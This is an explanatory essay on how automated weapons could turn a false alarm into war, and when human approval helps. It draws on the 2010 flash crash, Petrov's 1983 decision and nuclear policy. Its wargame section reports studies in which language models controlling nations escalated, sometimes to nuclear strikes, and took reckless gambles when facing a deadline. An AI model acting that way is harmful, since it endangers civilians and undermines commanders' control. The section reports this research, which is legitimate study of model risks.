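If two countries' automated defences start firing at each other, each commander's stop control works only on their own side's weapons. Some people therefore argue that the slowness of human approval is valuable, because even a reviewer who catches few errors gives both sides time to find out what is happening before they retaliate.

### How a false alarm becomes a real attack

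Suppose two hostile countries, North and South, have bases on opposite sides of a strait. Each base has interceptors, and each side's software is also allowed to strike an attacking launcher without human approval.

1. At 0 seconds, North's software mistakes a flock of birds for incoming drones.
2. At 10 seconds, North fires six interceptors out over the strait.
3. At 15 seconds, South's radar detects six fast missiles coming towards it, and South's software classifies them as an attack.
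4. At 25 seconds, South fires at the missiles and at the launcher they came from.
5. At 70 seconds, South's missiles destroy the launcher and kill its crew.
6. At 75 seconds, North's software fires at South's launchers. This time the attack it is answering is real.

Each side now has a recording that seems to show the other attacking first, and neither commander has had time to make a phone call.

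What happens next depends on how many further attacks each attack provokes on average. If that number, $g$, is below 1, the fighting dies out, and the expected total number of attacks is

$$1 + g + g^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-g}$$

With $g$ = 0.5, the total is two. With $g$ = 1.2, the fighting grows until somebody stops it or runs out of weapons.

An officer who refuses 30% of the counterattacks lowers $g$ from 1.2 to 0.84, and the fighting then ends after about six attacks on average. An officer who spends ten minutes on each request but approves them all leaves $g$ at 1.2, though the delay slows the fighting from about 72 rounds an hour to about five and gives the two governments time to talk. If they don't use that time, the same war still happens a little later. Kyle Brown, Julian Gould and Jesse Hamilton similarly warn in the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Preventing a flash war*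 that human involvement may only delay escalation.

### The flash crash of 2010

The best-documented case of fast automated systems amplifying one another comes from the stock market. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, a mutual fund group started selling 75,000 futures contracts tied to the S&P 500 index of American shares, worth about $4.1 billion. Its program was set to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price.

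That rule created a feedback loop. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, at first bought some of the contracts and then sold them on. This raised the trading volume, so the fund's program could sell faster. Its target would be 900 contracts a minute at a volume of 10,000 and 7,200 at a volume of 80,000, even if there were no new buyers.

The contracts lost 5.1% of their value in 13 minutes. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010) examined records that identified the account behind every trade. They concluded that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but made it worse, partly by taking the last contracts at each price before slower traders could.

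At 2:45:28 pm, when buy orders had fallen to less than 1% of their level at the start of the day, the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's software paused trading in the contracts for five seconds. Prices stabilised when trading resumed, and rose 6.4% over the next 23 minutes. But many individual shares kept falling, and more than 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60% above or below those of a few minutes earlier. Schapiro (2010), then chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission, told the Senate that the Dow Jones index's fall of 9.16% was too small to trigger a halt of the whole market.

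The crash is good evidence that a pause can break a feedback loop. It is weaker evidence for human approval, because software imposed the pause and five seconds was enough. The pause probably worked so quickly because no disaster had justified the low prices. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that official advisers later said five seconds might be too short after major news. Similarly, a real missile attack would still be a threat after a pause.

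### Nobody can halt both sides

Scharre, the former Pentagon official, compared the crash to a possible "flash war" in Foreign Policy (2018), and later told the podcast 80,000 Hours that war has "no rough way to call timeout". A stock exchange can stop every trader at once, so nobody loses by stopping. In a war, if North pauses and South doesn't, North may lose its remaining launchers.

The comparison fails in other ways too. Exchanges cancelled many of the most extreme trades afterwards, but an explosion can't be undone. Traders mostly want the market to keep working, whereas an attacker may want the fighting to escalate.

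Brown, Gould and Hamilton propose a treaty that would build circuit breakers into every country's military AI. If the number of combatants, fronts and types of weapon rose too fast, the systems would pause or scale back offensive action but continue reconnaissance. The three accept that an aggressor might stay just below the threshold and the defender might suffer some tactical defeats during a pause.

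Measuring escalation may be even harder. In the strait, North would count a flock of birds as enemy weapons. Each country would also have to trust that the other had not secretly removed its circuit breaker. A narrower promise would be easier to check. For example, both countries could agree never to send interceptors past the middle of the strait, and radar on either shore could confirm that they hadn't.

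### Stanislav Petrov's decision

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was commanding a Soviet early-warning bunker south of Moscow when the satellite system signalled an American missile launch, followed by four more. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) recounts that it was a tense time, with the United States preparing to deploy new missiles in Europe. Petrov reported the warnings as a false alarm. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had triggered them.

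Petrov later explained that the United States would have opened a nuclear war with a barrage rather than five missiles. According to Physics Today, he also distrusted the satellites, and the more reliable ground radar showed nothing unusual. But Scharre says Petrov still put the chance that the attack was real at about 50%.

Several steps still separated the alarm Petrov received from a launch, although popular accounts often credit him with preventing a nuclear war. Chatham House explains that the alarm could have led to a preliminary command, which would have readied the chain of command for a launch order. Soviet forces were also designed mainly to retaliate after an attack had landed, so the leadership had less reason to act on a warning alone.

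The case shows that a person can use knowledge the warning system lacks, but not how often people do so. One success in one trial is compatible with any success rate above 5%, and this trial is famous because it ended well. The captain of the Vincennes also had a few minutes to think and still fired.

Software could have waited for the radar too, if engineers had required confirmation from a second kind of sensor. Petrov had the advantage of not needing anyone to write that rule beforehand. His case is a good argument for keeping people in the decision when a situation is new, but a weaker one when engineers have already seen the same false alarm many times.

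### Nuclear launch

The argument for delay is strongest for nuclear weapons, because a mistaken launch could kill millions of people and nobody could recall the missiles. Waiting carries little risk if a country's submarines would survive an attack and could retaliate hours later. Waiting is riskier if most of the country's missiles sit in silos that the enemy could destroy within half an hour, which is why Scharre worries about leaders launching on a warning. Weapons that can survive a first strike may do more to make a human decision possible than any promise about AI.

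In November 2024, presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping endorsed the principle that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons (The News International, *US, Chinese security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for military AI*, 2026). Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues count seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but Israel and North Korea, as having said something similar (*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, 2026).

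These are statements of policy. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) notes that governments have readily said they will not let AI decide on a nuclear launch but have not made this a formal commitment. The Senate committee's defence bill would ban the practice in American law. Meanwhile, nuclear agreements have weakened. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026 without a successor, and the review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty ended in May without consensus.

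Even under a binding promise of human control, a president could make the final decision personally but rely on false information from AI. In September 2026, American and Chinese experts warned that an AI system interfering with a nuclear command network could leave either government only minutes to judge whether the other had attacked, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026). The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) calls for turning the "broad political principle" into operational safeguards. One such safeguard could be a rule that a sensor outside the AI's control must confirm any AI warning before it reaches the president.

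### Wargames with people and with language models

The RAND Corporation's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) describes a wargame in which human players commanded partly autonomous forces in a future conflict in East Asia. The speed of the autonomous systems led to escalation that the players had not intended. Players also switched their systems to more autonomous settings to show resolve, which is worrying because it makes an accident more likely when tension is high. But this was a single game with no comparison group using slower forces.

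Researchers can run far more war games with language models than with people. Rivera and colleagues (2024) let models control invented countries, and most of the models escalated, sometimes suddenly and in rare cases to nuclear use. In a simulated crisis between the United States and China, Lamparth and colleagues (2024) found that models could be more aggressive than national security experts.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. Each turn, both sides chose an action at the same time, from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The simulation occasionally replaced a choice with a more aggressive one to represent an accident, and only the side whose choice was replaced knew it was an accident.

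Accidents occurred in 86% of the games. GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war twice, both times because an accident escalated its action beyond the lower step it had chosen. In one case, it had already chosen a large nuclear campaign, so the accident completed an escalation that was well under way. Across all the games, opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear threats and strikes, and no model made a concession.

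Twelve of the games had a deadline, which changed GPT-5.2's behaviour dramatically:

| GPT-5.2 | No deadline | Deadline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Median peak escalation, where 1,000 is all-out nuclear war | 175 | 900 |
| Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons or went further | 17% | 100% |
| Games won against other models | 0% | 75% |

The deadline was the turn on which the game ended, and it didn't shorten the time for thinking about each move. The table is therefore evidence that a model facing defeat may gamble, rather than evidence for slower decisions. A human approver would face the same deadline. The scenarios with deadlines also differed in other ways, so Payne can't fully isolate the effect of time.

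Jensen and colleagues asked eight models about 151 nuclear policy scenarios, 76 of which concerned escalation, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons between 8% and 23% of the time. Nearly all of these choices were threats. The model that chose to use nuclear weapons most often did so in only 1.9% of its answers. When a model was asked the same escalation question five times, with the options in a different order each time, it gave the same answer all five times for only 43% of questions, so a commander who repeated a question might get different advice.

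The language a model reasons in can also matter. Touchent's *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) tested nine models in a game between two invented countries and varied only the language. Some recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. However, the rules made a strike attractive, because only one country had nuclear weapons and it won by launching them.

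These simulations can reveal weaknesses in models before an army relies on them. They can't estimate the probability of a real war, because the designers choose the crisis, the options and what counts as winning, and nobody in them fears dying. The models tested are also older than the best ones now available. More importantly, none of these studies ran the same crisis with and without a human pause, so they don't measure how much escalation a pause would prevent.

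### When a slow defence is more dangerous

A defence that waits for human approval may encourage an enemy to attack. In the earlier raid, sixteen of the twenty drones would get through at a base with one operator, compared with two at a base whose automatic guns stopped 90% of them. An enemy who needs five hits to close the runway has good reason to attack only the base with one operator. Payne's games also suggest this. When GPT-5.2 had no deadline, it was so reliably restrained that its opponents learned they could safely escalate against it.

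Reliable missile defences can also give leaders more time to decide. Suppose a country has 100 missiles in silos and fears a strike by 90 warheads, each of which would destroy one missile. A leader who waits for confirmation may have only ten missiles left. If automatic defences stop 80% of the warheads, 82 missiles survive, and the leader is under much less pressure to launch on an uncertain warning.

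But the same defences can frighten the other side. If it expects only ten of its missiles to survive a first strike, and the defences would stop eight of those, it has a reason to build more missiles or launch them sooner. This is a concern with national projects such as Golden Dome, the expansion of American missile defences that President Trump announced in January 2025. Guns that protect one base from drones are much less of a concern because they don't threaten anyone's ability to retaliate.

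### Which actions should wait

The argument for delay is that it helps avoid provoking an opponent, so it applies to actions that harm people or property on the other side. Most defensive actions do no such harm. A water company that isolates its own laptop gives a foreign government nothing to retaliate for, and a country whose missile is shot down over its enemy's base had already decided to fire it.

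| Action | What the other side may lose | Does the argument for delay apply? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Isolating one's own computers | Nothing except access it had stolen | No |
| Shooting down missiles or drones over one's own base | Weapons it had already launched | Rarely |
| Shooting down a crewed aircraft near a border | Its crew, or a plane full of civilians | Yes, if there is time |
| Disabling a server abroad that an intruder is using | Possibly a hospital's server that the intruder had hijacked | Yes |
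| Striking the launcher an attack came from | People and equipment on its own territory | Yes |
| Launching a nuclear weapon | Possibly whole cities | Always |

Some of these actions may still need approval for other reasons, as isolating a pump server does.

Separating interception from counterattack would have stopped the fighting across the strait. South's interceptors could still have fired automatically at the six missiles, but its officer would have had to approve the strike on the launcher. After a few minutes' wait, South's officer would have learned that nothing had hit the country, and North's officer would have had time to recognise the birds. The two countries would have lost some expensive interceptors, but nobody would have died.

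If the attack had been real, waiting could have given the launcher time to fire again. A launcher that takes twenty minutes to reload can't fire again during a ten-minute wait. But if it can fire six more missiles every minute, South may run out of interceptors before the officer decides, and the case for striking at once becomes much stronger.
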